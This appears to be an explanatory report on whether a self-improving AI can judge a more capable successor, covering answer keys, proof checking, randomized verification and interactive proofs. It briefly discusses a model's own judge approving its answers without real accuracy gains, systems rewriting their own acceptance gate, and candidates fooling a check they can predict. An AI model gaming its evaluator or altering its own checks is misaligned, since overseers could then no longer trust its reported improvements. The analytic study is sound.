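# Can an agent evaluate a successor system without already possessing the capability it seeks?

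## What evaluating a successor involves

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to make and choose a more capable system, which then helps to make and choose the next. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. He predicted that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Yampolskiy (2015) quotes this phrase in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

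Good's argument is about design. A machine that designs its own replacement must also find out whether the replacement is better, which is a separate problem because the machine could find a better design by luck and then discard it. A *successor* is a system that an agent has built, modified or received as its proposed replacement, and that is supposed to be more capable than the agent. The *parent* is the agent that must decide whether to accept the successor. The parent may be a program that rewrites its own code. A human research team choosing its next model is in much the same position, although Yampolskiy counts that as only indirect self-improvement because the scientists themselves don't change.

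### The loop, and how it goes wrong

The parent proposes a change, evaluates the result, keeps or discards it, and starts again from whatever it kept. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a diagnosis step before the proposal. In its example, a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches drafts an instruction to run the tests first, tries the instruction on fresh tasks, and keeps it if the results improve. Pu, Gao and colleagues call a system "recursive" only if it also revises how it makes later changes. This report uses the word more loosely, for any process in which each accepted successor helps make and choose the next one.

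A little notation, adapted from Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, makes the role of evaluation exact. Write $J(\theta)$ for the true average score of a system $\theta$ over all the tasks it might face. In round $t$ the candidate's true score differs from that of the current system by $\Delta_t$, which may be positive or negative. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the parent accepts the candidate and 0 if it does not. After $T$ rounds,

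$$J(\theta_T) = J(\theta_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\Delta_t .$$

Proposing changes determines the $\Delta$s, and evaluating them determines the $A$s. Capability rises over the loop if the accepted differences sum to more than zero. It stays the same if the parent rejects every change, and drifts if the parent keeps accepting changes that only look good.

The parent observes only a difference in scores on a sample of tasks, never $\Delta_t$ itself. Suppose two systems each solve about half of their tasks and the parent tests both on 200 of them. If the outcomes are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a candidate that is really two points worse will score higher about one time in three.

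Gao and colleagues measured how such mistakes affect a loop. They let agents running on two different language models rewrite their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They varied the rule that accepts or rejects a change, which they call the gate. With a greedy gate, which accepts anything that scores higher on the validation tasks, an average of 45.59 percent of the accepted changes were not improvements. With a gate that required statistical evidence, the share was 2.78 percent. The greedy loops also fell, on average, by as much as five points from an earlier peak, compared with about a twentieth of a point with the statistical gate.

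The greedy loops still improved in all six combinations of model and benchmark. They finished ahead of the statistical gate in two of the six, and their final gain averaged about 23.6 points, against 24.8 for the gate. One very strict gate did much worse because it accepted no change in any run, so its agents ended where they had begun. A loop can evidently improve despite many false acceptances, as long as the real gains outweigh them, but not if the parent never recognises an improvement.

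Errors of this kind are mostly noise, which larger samples reduce. A test that measures slightly the wrong thing is harder to fix. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Suppose there are ten tasks and a time limit. The original system can solve all ten tasks, but too slowly to meet the limit, so it scores zero. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the system scores five but can solve only five tasks. No step involved noise or cheating, and the gate measured the timed score perfectly. The example shows that drift is possible, but not how common it is, and an occasional test with a longer time limit would expose it. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites a similar case from practice, a loop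 in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers while the model's accuracy on a hidden test did not change.

### Four abilities

"Evaluating a successor" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about whether a parent can do it comes from confusing them. For example, a weak chess player might have to choose which of two much stronger players to send to a tournament.

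She might try to *produce* the answers herself, finding the best move in a difficult position and then seeing which of the two players finds it too. She can't do this in the positions that matter, which is why she is sending someone else.

She might instead *check* an answer that someone gives her. Suppose a player claims a forced checkmate in three moves and writes out the reply to every possible defence. She can check this if she knows the legal moves and can recognise checkmate. The written-out replies are a *certificate*, which is extra information supplied with an answer that makes its correctness easy to check. Her check has *soundness* if it rejects wrong answers, either always or with a stated probability, so it is not sound if she tends to overlook a defence. Some chess answers can't be checked by going through a short list of replies, such as the claim that a quiet pawn move gives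 a small advantage thirty moves later.

She can *rank* the two players without looking at any of their moves, by having them play each other and counting the wins. However, the match can give the wrong ranking. A player who wins 60 percent of the games against the other, with no draws, will still lose a 20-game match about 13 percent of the time. The parent's version of this task is to tell which of $J(\theta_A)$ and $J(\theta_B)$ is larger, and for systems with many uses, even the meaning of "larger" has to be decided. Yampolskiy points out that an improvement in one domain may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to claim that the new version is better overall.

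The club wants to know whether its choice will do well at the tournament, against opponents neither candidate has met. To *certify* a system is to give grounds for expecting it to do well on tasks not yet seen. A match result alone does not supply those grounds. The club has to add a premise, for example that the tournament will resemble the match, or that the club understands something about how the winner thinks. A machine-learning researcher adds the premise by drawing the test tasks from the same source as the future ones and not letting the self-improvement loop use them to select systems. Of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, Chen and colleagues found that only 60 percent reported a test on tasks that had played no part in selection.

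Making the next successor is one of the tasks a parent system has not yet seen. A system can be better at chess or programming without being better at improving itself. The clean way to test for self-improvement ability is to have the earlier and later systems each improve the same starting point on the same budget, then compare the results. Of the 26 studies in the same census that claimed a better improvement procedure, 4 made this comparison.

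The four abilities depend on one another only loosely. Someone who can solve a problem that has exactly one right answer can check other people's answers by comparison. Someone who can check individual answers can rank two systems on a set of problems by counting how many each gets right. But the chess player ranked her candidates without being able to judge their moves, though chess makes this easier because the rules determine who has won. And checking past answers, however many, does not certify future ones.

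### Where a verdict can come from

Whichever of these a parent attempts, it needs some source for its verdict. There are five main ones.

- An *answer key* is a set of correct answers with which the parent compares the candidate's outputs.
- A *verifier* is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer and need not be able to produce one.
- A proof about the design derives, from the successor's code or specification, that it will do better than the parent, before anyone runs it.
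- *Environmental feedback* is a result that the world, a simulator or an opponent returns after a system acts, such as a win, a crash or a measured speed.
- A judge's opinion is a score from a person or from a *learned judge*, a trained model that scores outputs for which no exact check exists.

An answer key does not always require someone to have solved the problems. A chess composer can start with a checkmate and take moves back until the checkmate is hard to see, and so know the solution without having to find it. This is a *planted problem*, one that its author builds backwards from the solution. Multiplying two large primes and asking for the factors is another example. Environmental feedback does not always require an outside world, because a game-playing system can play against copies or earlier versions of itself. Testing or training a system this way is called *self-play*.

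Any fixed test has an *evaluation ceiling*, the level beyond which it can no longer tell better candidates from worse ones. A book of chess puzzles, for example, can't show which of two players is better if both solve every puzzle. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which a robot system tried to extend its own skills. The loop reached an evaluation ceiling on skills that already had full marks. The gate for accepting changes to those skills required zero improvement, and about two dozen changes passed on a replay of the same situations the proposing system had seen. The study concludes that the selecting side of the loop, not the proposing side, determined what the robot learned.

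These sources differ in how far a parent can trust them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank them from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers, followed by tests and other results of running a program, learned judges, and a system's confidence in its own work. They find that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use sources near the top of this ranking, but caution that this is a qualitative pattern and not a measured law. For the least reliable source, they cite an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change from round to round fell by 55 percent, and a single verification step in the third round increased it again. The fall could also mean that the answers had become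 good, so the experiment is better evidence that self-criticism stalls than that it misleads. The ranking considers only reliability, but proof checkers cover few tasks and learned judges cover nearly all of them, so a parent with an ambitious successor may have to use the sources it can trust least.

### The question

A *level of capability* is the range of tasks that a system can solve with a given amount of time and computation. The limits matter because with unlimited time even a weak chess program could search every line of play. Suppose a candidate may have reached a level that the parent has not. By definition, the parent cannot produce the answers at that level. Can it still check a single answer, rank two candidates, or certify that one of them will do well on tasks that nobody has yet set?

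The computer scientist Matt Mahoney has argued that a tester must be the equal of what it tests. If he is right, the parent loses all three abilities along with the ability to produce. His opponents need only one of the three to survive, in enough domains to matter. By the sum above, the parent can use that ability imperfectly and make mistakes in both directions, provided that what it accepts adds up to more than zero. But it has to manage this in round after round, and each successor it accepts becomes the parent that must judge the next.

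## The case that only an equal can test a more intelligent system

In *Is there a model for RSI?* (15 June 2008), Mahoney asked SL4, a mailing list about superhuman intelligence, whether anyone knew of a working model of recursive self-improvement. He listed four arguments that it is possible and four that it is not. One argument against is that an agent able to "reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent" would already be that smart. Mahoney did not derive this claim. He added that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200.

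Mahoney had a narrow kind of process in mind. It excluded genetic algorithms, in which programs change at random and an external scoring function determines which survive, and agents that receive outside information about how to improve. Five days later he explained that the parent must have "sole authority" to decide which of its children are fit. When someone proposed a model in which deliberately weakened agents repair themselves, he replied that it would count only if the agents could tell whether their offspring still had the weakness. Most of the suggested tests of superhuman ability, such as winning an election or making a hit film, rely on the judgement of a large group of people, who are together more intelligent than any one of them. Mahoney asked how humanity could collectively test for an intelligence greater than its own.

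By September, Mahoney also required that the agents know their goal, how to compute it and how to test their offspring, in a message quoted by another list member, Denis (2008). Combined with his June claim, this requirement would make recursive self-improvement impossible by definition. A process would qualify only if the parent could test its successor, and a parent that could do so would already be as intelligent as the successor. Mahoney did not apply the definition that strictly, since the same message lists computer-aided design of faster computers as a possible example.

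Yampolskiy similarly argues in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) that a system trying to become more intelligent across all possible environments would have to work out how to test for intelligence above its own level. He calls this problem unsolved but does not say it is unsolvable. Like Mahoney, he observes that people know little about testing above an IQ of 200.

The limit at 200 comes from how IQ is defined and has little to do with the tester's intelligence. An IQ score ranks a person among other people, on a scale with a mean of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15. If scores follow a normal curve, about one person in 76 billion has an IQ of 200 or more, so there is no group of people to calibrate such a score on. A tester could still compare two systems beyond that point by counting the problems each one solves.

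Yampolskiy also reports a difficulty that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis raised in 1990. A self-improving system has top-level structures that direct everything else it does, and it may change those too. The system then has nothing at a higher level with which to judge whether the change was good. The gate is one such structure. A system that rewrites its gate can submit the new gate to the old one, but the old gate will apply the old standard, including its faults. Greater intelligence would not help, because a system of any intelligence has some highest level. An equal of the successor would therefore have the same problem. A fixed standard outside the part that changes does help. Gao and colleagues used one, the share of false acceptances, to compare their gates.

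### Arguments about producing a successor

Mahoney's sentence covers both producing and testing a more intelligent system, although a parent may be able to do one and not the other. Most of the formal arguments on the negative side are about producing one. Yampolskiy gives this proof by contradiction.

Suppose a program $R_1$ cannot solve some problem $X$, but it rewrites its own source code and the new version solves $X$. Since $R_1$ did the rewriting, the rewriting could count as part of how $R_1$ solves $X$. But then $R_1$ could solve $X$ all along, which contradicts the starting assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that $R_1$ can't produce any modification that would let it solve $X$. Informally, he says, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent would already be as capable as the new one.

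The proof works only if "capable" covers everything that $R_1$ could ever reach by rewriting itself, in any number of steps, with unlimited time and no outside input. If $X$ lies outside that range, no rewrite will reach it, but this only restates the assumption. When people say that a program cannot solve a problem, they usually mean that it can't do so as it stands and in the time available. In that sense, a program can without contradiction write a successor that solves problems it cannot. For example, suppose $R_1$ needs 1,000 hours for each problem of a certain kind, and its users can wait only ten. It spends 5,000 hours writing $R_2$, which needs one hour, so the users can now get an answer in time. For a hundred such problems, $R_1$ would take 100,000 hours working directly, but 5,100 hours if it wrote $R_2$ first, even though the two programs are equally capable under the proof's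 definition.

The proof also fails when $R_1$ receives outside input. If $R_1$ reads a textbook or receives the result of an experiment and then solves $X$, the original assumption still stands, because it was about $R_1$ without that input. In his longer paper of the same year, Yampolskiy himself leaves open whether recursive self-improvement can happen in an isolated system or needs contact with the world. The proof does not apply to a parent that only has to judge a candidate received from elsewhere.

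Mahoney also argued that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. The *algorithmic complexity* $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. As Mahoney stated it, the claim is false. Peter de Blanc, whom Thomas McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply on the same list, imagined a machine that makes a copy of itself with the model number increased by one. Its line of descendants is infinite and no two are the same, but only finitely many machines have a complexity no greater than that of the first. So some machine in the line must make a copy more complex than itself.

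McCabe supplied the correct theorem. The complexity of a program's output is at most the complexity of the program plus that of its input, plus a small constant:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(f) + K(x) + c .$$

Now take a sequence of programs $P_1, P_2, P_3, \dots$ in which each writes the next with no outside input. Anyone can specify the $n$th program by giving the first program and the number $n$. Writing down $n$ takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so

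$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + O(\log n).$$

Yampolskiy reports that Mahoney proved a logarithmic bound of this kind in a later paper, for programs that each score higher than the last on a given function. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. After a million generations, the latest program could have only about 20 more bits of complexity than the first, plus a small overhead.

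The bound is correct, but algorithmic complexity does not measure running time. A short program that contains the rules of chess can work backwards from every possible checkmate and compute the best move in every position with seven or fewer pieces. The resulting table fills many terabytes, yet its algorithmic complexity is hardly greater than the program's. Someone who has the table can look up a move at once instead of waiting for the program to finish an enormous computation. McCabe similarly argues that a billion PCs probably have little more complexity than one PC but are far more useful. He adds that any device in the real world receives very complex input. That input makes $K(x)$ large in his inequality, so the limit rises with the complexity of what the system observes.

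Mahoney came close to conceding the point about running time. In the September messages that Denis quotes, he announced that he had written a recursively self-improving program, which he called "rather trivial". Two days later, he agreed that under his own definitions it was no different from a simple program that has a goal and would produce better output if it could run longer.

### The bootstrap fallacy

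The negative side can also cite a long record of failure. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, says researchers came to speak of a "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, included self-improvement among their proposed topics of study. Decades of attempts followed, and the programs kept stalling at a disappointing level. The best known are Douglas Lenat's AM, which searched for new mathematical concepts, and its successor Eurisko. Both seemed to work well at first and then stopped making progress. Automatic programming, in which programs write programs, was a strong subfield around 1980 but had largely disappeared by the time Hall wrote. Its one strong survivor was genetic programming, which breeds programs by random change and selection. It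 reached the same ceiling of complexity, which Hall attributes to the limits of search.

If Hall is right about the cause, these programs failed because they could not find better candidates. Genetic programming is the clearest case, because it stalled even though it normally has a working scoring function that its human designers supply. These failures are therefore little evidence about whether a parent can evaluate a successor. They are also old, and the loops that Gao and colleagues ran did improve, though on benchmarks that people had made for them.

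Hall did not think the bootstrap fallacy was a fallacy. He thought the people who called it one had generalised from brains and programs below the level of capability at which unlimited self-improvement becomes possible. One of his counterexamples is evolution, which by their reasoning should have stalled at single-celled life. Evolution also bears on testing, because natural selection has no intelligence, yet it has selected for intelligence over hundreds of millions of years and produced human beings. Hall found science the most compelling example. Memory and lifespan limit every individual scientist, but there is no obvious limit to what the scientific community can learn.

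Mahoney's definition excludes both examples because the selection or the information comes from outside. He could legitimately define his subject that way, but a parent that wants to know whether its successor is better has no reason to ignore experimental results, and his claim does not apply to a parent that uses them.

### The argument about testing

There remains Mahoney's claim that testing takes an equal. He did not say why, but the following is a natural reconstruction.

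1. To test whether a candidate has some capability, the parent needs the correct answers to problems that require it.
2. To have the correct answers is to have the capability.
3. Therefore, a parent that can test for a capability already has it.

Premise 1 is false if the parent can recognise a correct answer that it did not already know. The weak chess player could do this when someone showed her a forced checkmate with every reply written out. Mahoney considered problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, and objected that choosing hard ones takes as much intelligence as solving them. Premise 1 also leaves out ways to rank two systems without knowing the answers, such as the match that the weak player had the two players play.

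A defender of the argument could reply that anyone who can recognise an answer in effect has it, because she can try every possible answer until she finds the right one. Similarly, a parent that could recognise a more intelligent program could list all programs in order of length, test each one, and run the first that passed. (This ignores Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites as an obstacle to testing arbitrary programs.) On this view, a parent that could test such a program could also produce one, and so would already have the capability. This may be why Mahoney put "produce or test" in one sentence.

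However, this reply needs unlimited time, just as Yampolskiy's proof does. A safe with six dials of 100 positions each has a trillion combinations. A thief can tell when the door is open, but trying one combination per second could take him nearly 32,000 years. There are about $10^{301}$ possible programs of 1,000 bits, which is the length of a line or two of text, so a parent that can recognise a better program may be unable to find one in any realistic amount of time.

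Premise 2 confuses having the answers to some questions with having a method for answering all of them. Suppose a subject consists of a million possible questions, and the parent has an answer key for 200 of them, drawn at random. If the parent simply looked up answers in the key, it could answer 0.02 percent of the subject. But it can use the key to estimate what share of the million a candidate would get right, with a standard error of at most

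$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{200}} \approx 3.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This formula does not include the size of the subject. If there were a billion questions, the same key would give the parent a thousandth as much ability, but the test would be just as precise. A clerk who marks a physics exam from an answer sheet is in much the same position. The estimate depends on the key being correct and the candidate never having seen it.

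### Where the key comes from

The negative argument is strongest when a test needs an answer key. A clerk can mark a physics examination because a physicist wrote the key. If nobody has a method for answering the questions, it is not clear who could write it.

The parent can't use its own answers as the marking key. Suppose it gets 70 percent of the hard questions right. An exact copy of the parent would score 100 percent, while a successor that is always right would score 70, so the parent would reject a perfect successor in favour of a copy of itself. More questions would not help, because the parent's answers to those would contain errors too.

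The agent could ask someone more capable to write the test, which is how most school examinations work. But this helps only up to the level of the most capable system or person available. Beyond that, Mahoney's question about humanity as a whole applies again.

The parent could instead work more slowly. If it can answer a question correctly given a week, it can write an answer key for 200 questions in a little under four years, or in one week by running 200 copies of itself. With this key it can test whether a successor does in a minute what takes the parent a week, which would be a real difference in capability. A human team could do the same by spending months on questions that it wants a system to answer in seconds. But neither the parent nor the team can write a key this way for questions it could not answer in the time available.

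Some answer keys can be obtained without a method for solving the problem. A planted problem comes with its solution, and the key for a forecast of tomorrow's weather arrives tomorrow. Mahoney's argument therefore applies only to problems that have no such source of answers and whose correct answers nobody can recognise. The chess player's quiet pawn move might be one, at least for a parent that can't play the position out well. A plan for reforming a country's courts over fifty years is a more serious example, since the results would come long after the parent had to decide.

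Recursive self-improvement also requires harder questions with known answers as the successors improve. Suppose the first parent gets half the questions wrong on a 200-question test, and each accepted successor makes half as many mistakes as the one before. After five rounds the system makes about three mistakes, and the next improvement of the same size would change the score by only one or two questions, too few to distinguish from chance. The parent then needs a harder test with an answer key, and the candidate itself may be the only system able to write one.

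## The case that answers can be checked by a system that could not find them

A parent doesn't need an answer key if it can check the candidate's answers. On 20 June 2008, Mahoney listed five tests that are "hard to solve but easy to check": factoring the product of two random 1,000-digit primes, finding some integers in a list that add up to zero, writing a smaller program that outputs a given snapshot of Wikipedia, proving theorems, and winning at chess. Chess requires an opponent, but the parent can inspect the answers to the other four directly. Mahoney's objection was about choosing hard problems, and he did not dispute that a weak system could check the answers.

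### Searching and checking

A person might look for two smaller factors of 8051 by dividing it by each prime number in order. The first 22 primes fail, and the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Anyone given this answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051.

The gap grows with the length of the number. Multiplying two 1,000-digit primes by the school method takes about a million single-digit multiplications. Factoring the product by trying every prime in order would take more than $10^{990}$ divisions. Mathematicians know much faster methods, but none that could factor the product on an ordinary computer.

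An examiner can set a factoring problem by multiplying two primes, such as 83 and 97, and giving the candidate only their product, 8051. She can do the same with 1,000-digit primes, because there are fast ways to test whether a number is prime. She could not factor that product in her lifetime, but she can check the candidate's answer against the primes she chose.

Planting works only for problems that the examiner builds herself, while a certificate lets her check an answer to a problem from anywhere. In the *subset-sum* problem, for example, the task is to find numbers in a list of integers that add up to zero. Suppose she starts with the list 3, −8, 11, 14, −9 and adds −14, so that 3, 11 and −14 sum to zero and can serve as her key. A candidate that answers 14 and −14 is also right, but she would mark it wrong if she went by the key. If she adds up the candidate's numbers instead, she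 will accept either answer. She can also do this with a list that somebody else wrote, without knowing whether it has a solution. A list of 100 numbers has about $10^{30}$ subsets, but adding up any one of them takes at most 99 additions.

A program can also check a proof written in a formal language, even if it has no method for finding one, because each line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule and can be checked in turn. If a candidate proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, the check shows both that the theorem is true and that the candidate can do something new. A planted problem can't show as much, because somebody already knew its answer.

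Finding a proof can take far more computation than checking it. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) deals with sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons that sort any input of a given length. To prove that a list was the shortest possible, a program had to rule out an enormous number of alternatives. It logged about 70 million steps at which it could discard one partial network because another made it redundant. A separate program then used this 27-gigabyte log to confirm the result in just over six hours, without repeating the search.

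Some certificates are tiny even though the claim covers infinitely many cases. For example, a program might output 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It is easy to check that 21 divides both numbers, but not so obvious that no larger number does. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes programs that supply two extra numbers for this purpose. Here they would be −3 and 7, because

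$$21 = (-3)\times 1071 + 7\times 462 .$$

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. A person can check this using only multiplication, subtraction and division, without knowing how the program found the −3 and the 7.

### NP and an unproved assumption

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists usually count such a method as fast. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) describes NP in terms of a powerful prover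 who sends a certificate to a verifier with limited computing power, and points out that the certificate must be short but need not be easy to find.

The question of whether a list contains numbers that sum to zero is in NP, because those numbers are a certificate that the parent can check by adding them up. NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers. If a successor reports that no such numbers exist, the parent has nothing to add up, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that would work for every such list.

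If P and NP were the same class, anyone who could check such certificates quickly could also find them quickly. A parent that could recognise an answer to a problem in NP would then in effect have it, as the defender of Mahoney's argument claimed. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Mahoney raised the lack of a proof as one of his objections, saying that people believe these problems are hard only because many have tried and failed to solve them. Even 8051 is easy to factor for someone who notices that it equals $90^2 - 7^2$, or $(90-7)(90+7)$.

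A proof that P differs from NP would not show that every case is hard. In Mahoney's example, the list 1, 2, 3, ..., $n$ plainly has no subset that sums to zero, and plainly has one if −1 is added. Even if a parent can check the answers, it may not be able to pick out hard cases without solving them.

A parent choosing a successor doesn't need to assume that P and NP are different. It needs problems that its own methods can't solve in the time available but whose answers it can check. If P equals NP and the candidate has discovered a fast method that the parent lacks, the candidate's answers will pass the check and the parent will have none to submit, so the test will still rank them correctly.

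How much harder it is to find an answer than to check one also depends on what a failed check reveals. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) used a simple search procedure, with no neural network, to repair small logical programs. In the largest setting there were 2,187 possible programs, and trying them in order took 1,094 checks on average. When each failed check also returned an input on which the program was wrong, the search could skip other programs with the same fault and took 10.42 checks on average. These figures exclude the work of deciding which programs to skip, so the saving in computation may be smaller. A parent with an informative verifier could likewise find an answer with fewer checks, although 2,187 possibilities are very few compared with $10^{30}$.

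### Checking with random numbers

Some cheap checks use randomness and accept a wrong answer with a small probability. The best-known example is from 1979, when Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices, or square tables of numbers, without multiplying them. Suppose a program receives $A$ and $B$ and returns $C$ as their product:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

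The bottom-right entry should be 50, since 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, and the other three entries are correct. To check $C$, the parent picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones, which here has four possible values. It multiplies $B$ by $r$, multiplies $A$ by the result, and compares this with $C$ times $r$. If $C$ is the right product, the two always agree.

| $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
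| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The check catches the error exactly when the second number in $r$ is 1, which happens half the time. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Take a wrong entry, and fix every number in $r$ except the one that multiplies it. Changing that last number from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each round therefore catches a wrong product with a probability of at least one half. If the parent runs 20 rounds and picks a new vector each time, the chance of missing the error every time is at most

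$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

which is less than one in a million.

For matrices with two rows and columns, the check takes longer than multiplying. With 1,000 rows and columns, the school method takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes three products of a matrix and a vector (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*), or about three million multiplications, so twenty rounds take about 60 million. The best known methods of multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows take about $n^{2.37}$ steps, while the check takes about $n^2$. This gap, too, is between known methods, because nobody has ruled out multiplying in about $n^2$ steps. The check also depends on its random numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls it a longstanding challenge to remove even part of the randomness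 while keeping the check faster than multiplication.

The candidate must not know the random vector in advance. If it knew that the parent would use only (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column. The parent must also consider how many answers it will check. Lu distinguishes repeating an independent check on one answer, which makes the check more reliable, from drawing new answers until one passes. If a candidate submits a million different wrong products and the parent checks each with 20 rounds, the chance that at least one passes can reach about 60 percent. Another 20 rounds for each would bring this below one in a million. Lu adds that repetition does not help in the same way when a learned judge makes correlated errors.

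### Questioning a program about its own answer

Freivalds's method uses only the output. The *program checkers* that Blum and Kannan (1995) describe in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* may also run the program on other inputs and compare the results. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, so Blum and Kannan aimed only to find out whether the program's answer is right on one particular input.

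The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* defines a checker as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It must accept the program's answer with probability at least two thirds if the program is correct on every input, and with probability less than one third if the program is wrong on the input in question. The parent can make both kinds of error as rare as it likes by repeating the check and taking the majority verdict.

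For example, two *graphs*, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them, are *isomorphic* if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Two graphs with 30 points have about $10^{32}$ possible relabellings, and no known method is guaranteed to decide in polynomial time whether any two graphs are isomorphic. Suppose the program outputs "isomorphic" for two such graphs. The parent can put a marker on point 1 of the first graph, try the same marker on each point of the second graph in turn, and ask the program each time whether the graphs are still isomorphic. When it finds a partner for point 1, it leaves those markers in place and repeats the process for point 2 with a new marker. After at most 465 questions it has a complete matching, which it can check line by line. If the answers don't lead to a valid matching, at least one of them was wrong.

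*Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that questioning of this kind can take more computation than solving the problem, because the checker may run the program many times. This matters less to a parent, which cannot solve the problem itself and can let the successor do most of the computation.

### Interactive proofs

If the program's output is "not isomorphic", there is no matching to check. The parent can still test the claim, by a method that *Interactive proofs* introduces with a taste test. Marla tells Arthur that she can tell Coke from Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours each into an unmarked cup and tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left. She then tastes both and says which is which. They repeat the whole test until they have done it 50 times. If she can't taste the difference, her chance of getting all 50 right is less than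 one in a quadrillion. Arthur can check her answers even if he can't taste the difference himself, because he knows which drink he poured into each cup.

To check a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which graph it came from. If the claim is true, a capable prover can always tell. If the graphs are isomorphic, shuffled copies of the two look the same, so the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. Goldreich and colleagues show that after $m$ shuffles the chance of accepting a false claim is at most $2^{-m}$. The verifier knows the right answer to each question because it did the shuffling, so it can use the prover's answers to judge whether the graphs are isomorphic, which it could not decide on its own.

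This is an *interactive proof*. Its soundness does not depend on limits on the prover's intelligence or computing power, because neither helps the prover tell which graph the verifier picked if the shuffled copies look the same. That makes the method attractive to a parent whose successor might outwit it.

The technique also works on questions that seem much harder, such as how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. Take the formula "$x$ or $y$", writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial $g(x,y)=x+y-xy$ equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so adding up its values for the four combinations of $x$ and $y$ gives the correct count, 3. Suppose a prover claims the count is 4. The prover and the checker do all the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime, say 101.

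The verifier asks for the sum over $y$ alone, as a formula in $x$. The correct formula is $x+1$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim of 4, the prover has to send a different one, such as $2x+1$. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for $x$, say 10. The prover's formula gives 21, but the verifier computes $g(10,0)+g(10,1)$ as 11 and rejects the claim. Two different straight lines can agree at no more than one of the 101 values, so a false claim has at most a 1 in 101 chance of surviving.

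With more variables, the verifier repeats this step and fixes one variable in each round. A formula with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ combinations of values, but the protocol needs only about 50 rounds and a larger prime to keep the error small. A prover can also use the protocol to show that a formula has no solution, by proving that the count is zero.

In 1989, Adi Shamir proved the general result that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same (IP = PSPACE). *IP* contains the problems for which a prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every "yes" answer, with only a small chance of error. *PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as questions such as whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. Until then, researchers had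 thought that interaction added only a little to NP. *Lecture Notes 22*, a course handout, dates Shamir's proof to 26 December, 13 days after the proof that a prover could convince a verifier of counts of the kind above.

The theorem requires a very powerful prover. To prove that a formula has no solution, an honest prover must send exact sums over exponentially many combinations, which seems to be harder than determining whether a solution exists. According to the chapter, nobody knows whether a weaker prover would suffice. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, the prover must be able to solve other problems that are just as hard. So a weak parent could use these methods to test an enormously powerful successor, but the methods may not work on a successor that is only somewhat better than the parent, which is the usual case in recursive self-improvement.

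### Limits

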